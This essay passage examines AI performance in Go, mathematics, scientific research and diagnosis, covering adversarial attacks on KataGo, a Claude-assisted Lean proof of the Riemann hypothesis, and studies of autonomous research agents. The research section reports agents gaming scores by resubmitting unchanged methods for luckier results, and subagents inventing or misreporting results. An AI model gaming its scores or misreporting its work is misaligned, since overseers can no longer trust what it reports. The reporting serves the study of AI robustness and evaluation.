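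### How a weak player beats KataGo

Some much weaker players have beaten KataGo without a handicap. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes programs trained solely to defeat it. Each attacker played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's network to predict its replies.

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. One could dismiss these wins as a technicality, and a simple restriction on passing stopped the attack completely.

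The second attack is harder to dismiss. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. KataGo was running 4,096 simulations per move, which made it much stronger than the best humans, but it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. Its estimates of its chance of winning were also badly wrong in these games, however well calibrated they are in ordinary ones. For most of a typical game they were above 99%, often until one move before the capture.

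The attacker is bad at Go. Amateurs beat it easily, even though they would lose badly to KataGo. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method from the attacker's games and used it without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The researcher won even after giving the program a nine-stone handicap, whereas Shin Jin-seo had needed a two-stone handicap in his own favor.

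### Whether more training or search helps

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. A later network won all 50 games against the original attacker with only 32 visits per move. But after Wang and colleagues gave the attacker more training, it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against that network at 4,096 visits per move.

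Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried more thoroughly to solve the problem. They attacked newer versions of KataGo that had trained on more ring positions. They also put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo then trained against it. And they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, in case KataGo's type of network caused the weakness. The table shows how often attackers won.

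| Defence | Attacker | Visits per move by the defender | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| None | Original ring attack | 10 million | 72% |
| Practice on ring positions, to December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
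| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

Searching further reduces these errors, and an optimist could argue that more search and longer training will eliminate them. In the nine-round experiment, eight times as much search cut the separately trained attacker's wins from 81% to 4%. But the same defender still lost 42% of its games to another attacker, even with sixteen times that much search. Against the original attack, KataGo needed about 2,400 times as much search to cut its losses from 97% to 72% of games, and at that setting a single move takes over an hour on a good home computer.

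Training works well against any fixed attack, but attackers change their methods, and finding a new one often took little computing power. The separately trained attacker used less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender. Tseng and colleagues think that practice against a much larger collection of attacks might eventually work, and the defences did increase the computing power that attacks required. KataGo has also trained further since 2024, so its present weaknesses may be different. The optimist's reply is therefore plausible for a program whose developers deliberately search for its errors, but becoming superhuman in ordinary play did not by itself remove KataGo's errors.

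The likely cause is that KataGo learns by playing against itself. If neither side tends to build rings, it gets little practice with them. A similar problem arises in games with known solutions, such as Nim, in which players take turns removing objects from heaps and a short calculation gives the winning move. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) cites an argument by Zhou and Riis that programs trained through self-play can become champions at such games without learning the pattern behind perfect play.

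### Average and worst case

KataGo makes better decisions than any human on average, but it also makes errors that no competent human would make. The errors barely affect its average because they involve rings, which almost never come up in normal games. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019 without, as far as Wang and colleagues know, anyone exploiting the weakness. KataGo still fails Yudkowsky's test of efficiency, even relative to amateurs, because an amateur who has heard about the rings can predict one of its errors.

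The comparison is somewhat unfair, because nobody can stop Lee Sedol from learning and play millions of games against him to find out what confuses him. Such a search might well turn up strange errors in people too. But a person who lost to a ring would probably watch out for the next one. KataGo, which wasn't learning between games, made the same mistake in game after game, and even retrained versions lost to variants that people find no harder to defend against than the original attack.

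KataGo can't read an explanation of the ring attack. A superintelligence presumably could, and might avoid every ring after seeing one, as an amateur does. The Go results are therefore stronger evidence about systems that learn by self-play in one domain than about machines in general. A blind spot like KataGo's matters more when someone is looking for it. Someone who wants advice on an ordinary game should trust KataGo over any professional, but shouldn't count on it to beat an opponent who has studied the ring attack.

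## Mathematics: the Riemann hypothesis proof of November 2026

Go players always learn who won a game, but usually not whether a particular move was right. In mathematics, a computer can check every step of a proof if someone writes it out in enough detail. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in this form, which he had worked on with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics.

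### What the hypothesis says

Prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, become rarer as numbers get larger, and a formula estimates how many there are below any number. The Riemann hypothesis limits how far wrong the estimate can be. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, for example, and the limit on the error is about 1.1 million.

Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which extends the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … to complex numbers. A complex number has a real part and an imaginary part, so one can draw it as a point on a plane. The zeta function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros, and at infinitely many other points. Riemann conjectured that all the other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2, which puts them on one vertical line, the critical line.

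*The Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers* (2026) mentions a database of more than 103 billion nontrivial zeros, all on the critical line. That is good evidence but not a proof, because infinitely many zeros remain unchecked.

### The August result

In August 2026, Anthropic announced progress on a related problem. Mathematicians had already proved that at least 41.6% of the nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line. An unreleased research version of Claude raised this lower bound to 67.2%.

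Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas and none worked. Sumner asked it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, copies of Claude that each took on part of the work. They ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros and reviewed one another's arguments. The two sessions produced 31 million tokens (word fragments), roughly as much text as a couple of hundred novels.

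In 1973 Hugh Montgomery introduced techniques for studying how the zeros of the zeta function are spaced, but they depended on assuming the hypothesis. Other mathematicians later removed that assumption, and Claude's proof combined their work with a paper that Enrico Bombieri published in 2000. Ye (2026), in *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, has since derived the same bound from Bombieri's paper and another by Murty and Zaharescu, and asks whether somebody could have done so 26 years before Claude.

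If so, there was room for improvement in papers that specialists had already read. Better memory may have helped Claude find it, but the specialists knew this literature too, so Claude's willingness to try so many combinations was probably at least as important. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites an October preprint by Knausgård that raises the bound a little further, to 67.35%.

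None of this came close to proving the hypothesis. Even a proof that 100% of the zeros lie on the line would allow exceptions. Similarly, the share of whole numbers that are perfect squares shrinks to 0%, although there are infinitely many squares. The Oxford number theorist James Maynard said in Scientific American's *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math* that he saw no way to get from these approaches to a proof of the hypothesis. Anthropic didn't expect them to lead to a proof either.

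### The November proof

Alpöge took a different route. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. According to the four-page note he published with his own proof, he worked on it with an internal version of Claude from 6 October to 16 November.

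Stepanov's method counts the solutions of an equation by building a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a zero repeated ten times, there are at most ten solutions. Showing that a zero is repeated requires differentiating the polynomial, but ordinary differentiation doesn't work on whole numbers.

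Alpöge says that he found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations called theta lifts, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. According to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), Claude suggested a length equal to the square root of X, a quantity in the argument.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has since explained the basic argument in 15 steps. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, one central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but cannot be very large. A much simpler example shows how a limit on size can restrict the number of prime factors. A positive whole number below a million can't have more than seven different prime factors, because the product of the first eight primes is 9,699,690.

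Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, and published no version that people could read. He wrote that a full text would be more than 250,000 pages long, and many news reports repeated that figure. He later said the number was a joke, according to HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明*.

### What the proof checkers established

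A proof checker is a program that accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps. In Lean, a small piece of code called the kernel does this. The kernel can't check whether the theorem in the file matches the problem people wanted to solve, so somebody has to check that separately.

On 21 November, the communities that maintain Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, certified both the statement and the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

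1. **The statement is correct.** Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
3. **The code proves the right statement.** Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the one in Mathlib.
4. **The proof is valid.** Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

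The fourth check needed several programs because Lean has had bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since patched, that made Lean mark a bogus proof as checked. A bug in one checker is unlikely to appear in another that different people wrote in a different language. Two of the checkers also come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

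The mathematician Andrew Sutherland compiled all 175,187 files himself and found that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, so Alpöge and Claude had not assumed the hypothesis anywhere in the proof. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that one checker accepted the proof in about three minutes and another in about 28.

In September, OpenAI announced that an AI model had solved another famous problem, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. When Alpöge released his Riemann proof, mathematicians thought OpenAI's proof looked correct but had not fully vetted it, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*. The BBC reported on 2 December that researchers still had less confidence in it than in the Riemann proof, according to Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת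 רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*

### Who made which decision

The checkers confirm that the proof is correct, but not who came up with each idea. The table divides the work into five decisions, with an asterisk marking anything that rests on Alpöge's own account.

| Decision | August result | November proof |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Sumner chose the hypothesis, and Claude made progress on a related problem | Alpöge* |
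| Choosing the approach | Claude | Alpöge* |
| Finding the decisive steps | Claude | Alpöge found the chain, and Claude found its length and other key steps* |
| Judging what matters | Claude proposed a paper, and Anthropic's mathematicians set the result in context | Mathematicians are still working this out, with help from AI |
| Explaining | Claude wrote the paper, and Anthropic's mathematicians wrote a shorter note | Rubinstein and others, some with help from AI |

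People chose the problem both times, but the choice was easy. Mathematicians had agreed for generations that the Riemann hypothesis mattered, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for a proof since 2000. Neither case tests whether a machine can identify an important question that nobody has asked.

In August, Sumner also decided to continue after 650 failures. Anthropic says his input was mostly encouragement, such as "keep going", and that this seems to have helped Claude overcome its initial scepticism about making progress. In its paper on the result, Claude credits him with guiding the investigation (Claude 2026). Either way, Sumner, who is not a mathematician, judged better than Claude whether another attempt was worthwhile, or he was lucky. To know which, we would need to see how often Anthropic's staff told Claude to keep going and it still failed.

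The November division of labour is harder to establish. Alpöge says he steered the work towards an approach he understood and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He admits that he isn't yet expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense", so he may not be able to divide the credit accurately. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) credits Claude with the idea of the chain, but reports that follow his note more closely credit it only with the chain's length. Alpöge also works for the company that sells Claude, and he published the day after the company's stock market debut. This is a reason for caution about how much judgement Claude showed, but not for doubting the proof, because the people who checked it didn't have to trust him.

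Claude failed to prove the hypothesis in August, when a non-mathematician left the mathematical choices to it, and succeeded in November, when an expert, Alpöge, chose the approach. This suggests that Alpöge's choice mattered a great deal, but it is only one comparison, and the November attempt also lasted weeks rather than days and may have used a better model.

### How an answer key turns speed into results

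Speed is unusually valuable when a proof checker can pick out the correct proofs. Suppose each attempt at a proof has an independent 0.1% chance of being correct. A mathematician who makes ten attempts has about a 1% chance of finding a proof, while a machine that makes 5,000 has a more than 99% chance.

Now suppose that the only check is a referee who accepts every correct proof but also 1% of the wrong ones. From the same 5,000 attempts, the referee would accept about 5 correct proofs and 50 wrong ones. More than nine in ten of the accepted proofs would be wrong, and making more attempts wouldn't improve that proportion. The machine is equally fast and clever in both cases, but its many attempts produce a trustworthy result only when the check is reliable.

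Checking individual steps helps just as much. If each step in an argument has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that a thousand steps are all right is about 0.004%. With a checker, a machine can find each mistake and redo that step. Earlier in 2026, dozens of Claude agents worked this way to write a Lean version of the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that the agents took 11 days and proved 30,300 intermediate theorems. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has led a human effort to do the same since 2024, said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. People already had the ideas, so the gain was almost entirely in speed.

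Trying many ideas still requires some judgement. If none of the ideas a system can produce would work, producing more is useless, and Claude's first 650 produced no progress. Choosing a good approach makes each attempt more likely to succeed, much as AlphaGo Zero's network directs its search toward promising moves. The search is also expensive. The BBC reported estimates that AI companies spend tens of millions of dollars on computing when trying to solve problems like these.

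In September 2026, AI solved two of the 68 open problems in FrontierMath Erdős, about 3%, in a run with a fixed budget. That result is a better guide than the Riemann proof to how often AI succeeds when someone picks the problems in advance and limits the spending, because a celebrated success is little evidence of how many other attempts failed. But it doesn't show that AI is worse than mathematicians at choosing or solving problems. People had solved none of the 68, and nobody knows how many a group of mathematicians would solve on the same budget.

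A human may also have proved the Riemann hypothesis without AI. Within hours of the release of Alpöge's proof, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a 900-page draft of a different proof, which Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* says that Masullo had shared it with colleagues months earlier and that mathematicians are still working through it. If it holds up, at least one human could solve the problem unaided, though Brian Conrey, a leading specialist, told AFP that he didn't think any human was about to find Alpöge's proof. Volunteers with proof checkers certified 17 million lines of Lean in a day.

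### A proof that nobody fully understands

Many mathematicians regard a proof as incomplete until people understand it. William Thurston, a Fields medallist, argued in a 1994 essay that mathematicians succeed when they help people think more clearly about mathematics, and that producing theorems is not the end goal. According to *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* in The New Indian Express, Terence Tao, also a Fields medallist, compared what Alpöge and Claude did to "strip-mining the landscape" and said it had taught mathematicians almost nothing. Maynard was "super excited" by the proof but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI.

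How much this complaint matters depends on the value standard. The Lean proof is enough for someone who only needs to know whether the hypothesis is true, and it also establishes the many theorems that mathematicians had proved by assuming the hypothesis. But most of the work remained to be done on 21 November for anyone who wants ideas to use on other problems.

The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award Alpöge the prize. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the prize's rules date from "a pre-AI era" and any award must wait for formal verification. The rules require publication in a peer-reviewed journal and two years of scrutiny. By December, no journal had published a complete account that people could read.

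Explanations have come quickly, however. On 25 November, Luke Sernau of Anthropic, his colleagues and Claude cut the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Two other projects have produced expositions of 1,687 and 1,155 pages in ordinary mathematical language, but AI did much of the writing and nobody has fully reviewed them.

On 2 December, Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published a six-page note that she wrote with help from ChatGPT. She takes a weighted sum over certain primes and samples it only at fourth powers, such as 1, 16 and 81. She proves that the sum would at some point exceed a certain limit if any zero lay off the critical line, so the hypothesis is true if the sum stays within that limit. She relies on the Lean proof for the hardest part, which is showing that the sum does stay within it.

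A machine can shorten a proof by trying many shorter versions and checking each one in Lean, but only people can judge whether an explanation is illuminating, and they have to read it to do so. Sometimes a person then finds something much simpler. In October OpenAI released a 49-page AI proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, and a few weeks later Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he could summarise its argument in half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*.

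There is also early evidence against Tao's comparison. On 29 November, Axiom Math announced that it had extended Alpöge's method to a wider family of zeta functions. Its proof compiles but takes three outside results as axioms, and somebody still has to check that these match the published theorems. If they do, the Riemann hypothesis proof has already yielded a method that others can use, even though nobody yet fully understands the proof.

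## Scientific research: choosing what to test

Claude could try 650 ideas about the Riemann hypothesis because each attempt took only computing time. In most sciences, testing an idea requires an experiment, which takes time and money. Scientists therefore have to decide which question to work on, which experiment to run next, what the result means and when to give up. A mistake at any point can waste the rest of the work, as when someone runs a flawless experiment on a pointless question or abandons a good question after one bad test.

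AI systems currently do best at choosing and running experiments when they get a score for how well each one went. They do worse at deciding what a result means and when to change approach, and people still choose most of the research questions.

### Choosing the question

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* reported a discovery Claude made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The scientists had asked it to search a huge DNA database for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They had chosen the enzyme family but left Claude to decide which members deserved attention.

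About 950 Claude agents searched for 21 hours. According to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*, they collected more than 200,000 possible reverse transcriptases and narrowed them to about 3,500 candidates, then to about 20. One agent noticed a regularly repeating pattern in the DNA next to one of the genes. Biologists first noticed CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind today's gene editing, because of a similar pattern. The new system, which Anthropic named ART, occurs mainly in viruses that infect bacteria.

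In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain why such a search is hard to automate. Ordinary programs sort sequences by features specified in advance, so they miss other oddities. Experts can spot oddities by eye, but they can't look through billions of sequences. The agents worked for nearly 20,000 hours in total, or about ten working years for one person. Most of the agents' advantage is speed, though picking 20 candidates out of 3,500 without a formula for "interesting" also takes some judgement.

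A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). He told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" (also published by Scripps News as *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). He had used Claude throughout his research and uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a paper on the enzymes, and he worries that Anthropic trained later models on those drafts (The Insider, *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*). Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART.

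Nobody disputes that the repeats exist, and when Anthropic's scientists put them into *E. coli*, the bacteria produced small RNA molecules from them. But nobody has shown that the enzyme works, what the system does or whether it could edit genes. Anthropic may have been the first to publish a description of ART, but according to Mestre, it was not the first to find it.

Whether Claude found ART independently depends on whether Anthropic's statement about its training data is right. If it is, Mestre's work counts in Claude's favour, because specialists had separately decided that the same enzymes were worth years of study. If his drafts were in the training data, Claude may have been repeating someone else's judgement. Yoon and colleagues say the agents' transcripts show Claude recognising the repeats by reading the DNA directly. That is some evidence of independence, but a model that had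 learned from the drafts which enzymes to look at could have produced similar transcripts.

### Choosing the next experiment

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested how well AI agents choose experiments once people have chosen the research question. It covered ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, such as deceiving users or agreeing with their mistakes. For each behaviour, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had to find a way to train a small model to score better on three to five existing tests.

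Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed training methods, ran each one for about half an hour and received a score. It could also see what the other agents had tried. A method's score was the percentage of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from different tests with a geometric mean, which rewards improvement on all of them. A method that closes 10% of the gap on one test and 40% on another scores 20%, and a method that closes none of the gap on either test scores zero overall.

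For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after 6.4 hours on average. Agents that began from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own starting point, so the researchers' sense of where to look apparently didn't help the agents.

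Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers had no chance to revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, compared with about four human ideas per problem. If all the methods were equally good and their scores differed only through normally distributed noise, the best of 150 would score about 2.6 standard deviations above its true value on average, and the best of four only about one.

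Noise can't explain all of the results, because the agents' top methods also improved the models' behaviour on tests the agents had never seen. But that check compared the trained models with untrained ones, not with models trained using the human ideas. The experiment is good evidence that agents can find methods that work, but much weaker evidence that they choose experiments better than people who get the same feedback.

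For someone who just wants the problem fixed, the agents' extra attempts are an advantage. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the hardware for the experiments, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. But the results depended on the tests, which people had chosen. When agents worked towards a single test instead of several, the improvement didn't carry over to others. Chen and colleagues also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, which does not improve the model's behaviour.

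### Reading the results and changing course

Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse without a score to follow. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave it the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model that works with tables receives data unlike its training data. Claude couldn't look up the answers because they weren't online.

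Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and a separate budget for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded each agent's work as they would a conference submission, on a scale from 1 to 6. One agent's paper got a 2 and the other's got a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed twelve collaborators beforehand, and eleven answered a question about whether the agents would get stuck in errors they could not resolve. Nine expected this, but it did not happen. The agents' first hypotheses were also reasonable, and the original authors said these hypotheses resembled their own early approaches.

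But when those hypotheses ran into difficulty, the agents tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other discarded six approaches in its first 14 hours, then spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that no such approach could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this argument a "proof by example" fallacy.

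When a weak experiment finds no effect, the result is only slight evidence against the hypothesis. Suppose a hypothesis has a 50% chance of being right, and an experiment would detect the effect 30% of the time if it is right and give a false alarm 5% of the time if it is wrong. If the experiment finds nothing, the chance that the hypothesis is right falls only to 42%. A larger experiment that detected the effect 90% of the time would lower it to about 10%. The agents treated negative results from weak experiments as if they came from strong ones, even though they could afford better experiments and both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

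Each agent could send its drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections as the human graders. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they never started again with a new approach. The reviewer may not have had good judgement either, since one that rejected everything would also have rejected these two bad papers.

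Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same problems. The model managed its budget differently, spending all $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused.

Two research questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. The agents had to produce a paper, so they couldn't just report that they had failed. Some of the study's leaders acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway superintelligence is near. Most importantly, no human team had the same six days, and the original authors had worked for months, so the test can't show how Claude compares with people on an equal budget. Still, interpreting a failed test correctly doesn't take months, and the agents had the time and money to run better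 tests.

The two studies used the same model, and in each the conditions favoured the side that did better. The agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment had feedback that the humans lacked, while the humans in Kirgis and colleagues' had far more time. The studies also differ in whether attempts could be scored automatically. An agent that misreads a result in a scored task soon gets another score to correct the mistake, but in open-ended research the mistake may survive into the final paper. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI safety research could look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor agents notice. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subagent invented or misreported results. The main agent caught all five, which is encouraging, but the count excludes any errors that everyone missed.

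### How much more thinking would help

Even a system that made all these decisions well would have to wait for its experiments. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, discusses this limit in terms of the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much a task gains from more intelligence. He compares the limit to an air force that has run out of planes, where training more pilots doesn't help much.

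He lists five things that can limit what intelligence achieves:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have many theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. However well a superintelligence read the existing data, it might not be able to choose either.
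- **Intrinsic complexity.** Some systems are so tangled or chaotic that more thinking barely improves predictions.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, safety rules and people's habits slow down changes that are technically possible.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing can travel faster than light, for example, and computation needs a minimum amount of energy.

The time experiments take limits how much faster thinking can speed up research. If a ten-month project consists of three months of thinking and seven month-long rounds of experiments, a machine that thought infinitely fast would finish only about 1.4 times faster, in seven months. Most of that gain comes from the first tenfold increase in thinking speed.

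| Change | Thinking | Experiments | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 7 months | 10 months | 1 |
| Thinking ten times faster | 0.3 months | 7 months | 7.3 months | 1.37 |
| Instant thinking | 0 | 7 months | 7 months | 1.43 |
| Human speed, three rounds instead of seven | 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 1.67 |
| Instant thinking, three rounds | 0 | 3 months | 3 months | 3.33 |
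| Instant thinking, one round | 0 | 1 month | 1 month | 10 |

A better scientist needs fewer experiments. If each round of experiments has a one in seven chance of giving the answer, the project needs seven rounds on average. Choosing experiments well enough to raise that chance to one in three would reduce the average to three rounds. In the table, this better judgement alone saves more time than instant thinking alone. Together, they make the project 3.3 times faster.

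If the answer needs at least one month-long experiment, the speed-up can't exceed tenfold. But intelligence might also shorten the experiments, for instance by finding a way to replace live animals with cells in a dish. If each round took a week, a machine that needed three rounds and no time to think would finish in three weeks, about 14 times as fast as the original team.

Amodei expects large gains of this kind in biology. He estimates that AI systems smarter than Nobel Prize winners could raise the rate of major discoveries at least tenfold, and so fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He doubts that they could fit 100 years into one, because scientists have to repeat some experiments and design some equipment in sequence.

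His main evidence is that a small number of researchers make most of the major discoveries, often several each, which suggests skill rather than luck. He adds that many discoveries could have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR's repeats since the 1980s, but nobody turned the system into a general gene-editing tool for another 25 years.

Both arguments have some merit, but neither justifies a figure as precise as ten. Successful scientists also attract more money and better students, which helps them succeed again. Researchers spent part of those 25 years finding out by experiment what the CRISPR repeats were for, which they would not have learned just by thinking faster. It is also easy to pick out neglected ideas that later worked, because nobody keeps a list of the equally promising ones that would have failed.

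Protein design provides more direct evidence. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reported that Claude had designed proteins to bind to 15 targets with little human help. More than 20% of its designs worked in the laboratory, although the rate ranged from zero for one target to 90% for another. Enterprise DNA (2026), a secondary source, counts 354 successes among 1,320 designs and says a success rate of 10% to 15% is typical. On those figures, Claude needed fewer than four designs for each success, compared with the usual seven to ten.

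That comparison is rough, because no human team designed proteins for the same targets with the same software. The saving may also be mostly in money, since a laboratory can test many designs at once and halving their number doesn't halve the wait. Claude would finish sooner only if it needed fewer rounds of testing, or quicker ones.

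## Medicine: diagnosis, treatment and what happens to patients

Doctors, like scientists, have to choose which test to run next and interpret the result, often under time pressure. Researchers have compared AI systems with hundreds of doctors. On written cases, the best systems usually identify the right disease more often than the doctors do. Their advantage in choosing treatments is less certain, and few studies have measured whether patients end up healthier.

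### Diagnosis one question at a time

In October 2026, the journal Science published Microsoft's tests of its AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, the system correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, while generalist doctors who could consult reference works scored 36.1%. On 325 cases from an emergency department database, the scores were 80.3% and 46.8% respectively. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called the result a step toward "medical superintelligence", a phrase the company had already used in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*.

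Most earlier tests gave the AI system the whole case at once, which removes much of the difficulty. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's test, in which the doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model, the gatekeeper, holds the full case and reveals a finding only when asked for it. If the real patient never had the test that was ordered, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because answering "not available" would hint that the test was unhelpful. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and accepts it if the patient's treatment would be largely the same.

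The test also tracks cost, since anyone could improve their chances of a correct diagnosis by ordering more medical tests. Each round of questions and examination counts as a $300 visit, and the price of each medical test comes from a large American health system's 2023 price list. Microsoft estimates that the medical tests MAI-DxO chose in the Science study cost between a third and a half as much as those the doctors chose.

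MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes one language model play five members of a medical team. The first keeps a list of the three most likely diseases and updates their probabilities after each finding. The second picks the tests that best distinguish between them. The third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little information, and the fifth checks the others' work for consistency.

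In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without these instructions, OpenAI's o3 model focused on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. With the instructions, the system considered poisons available in a hospital and asked about hand sanitiser. The patient admitted drinking it, and a blood test confirmed the diagnosis at a total cost of $795.

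The underlying model still accounts for most of the lead over doctors. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 with a short, simple prompt scored 78.9% on the difficult cases, at about $8,400 a case. Adding MAI-DxO raised the score by about four percentage points and cut the cost by about $3,000, but made no significant difference to accuracy or cost on the emergency cases. The newer GPT-5.5 gained more from MAI-DxO on the difficult cases, rising from 72% to almost 87%, according to Inc. Russia, but also gained nothing on the emergency cases.

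### What the doctors lacked

The doctors in Microsoft's study worked alone. Hospitals usually give cases this hard to specialists or teams, and neither took part. Nori and colleagues give the example of a suspected cancer, where a family doctor forms a first idea of what is wrong and refers the patient to an oncologist, who orders the advanced tests. Failing to name the exact tumour doesn't necessarily mean the family doctor did that job badly.

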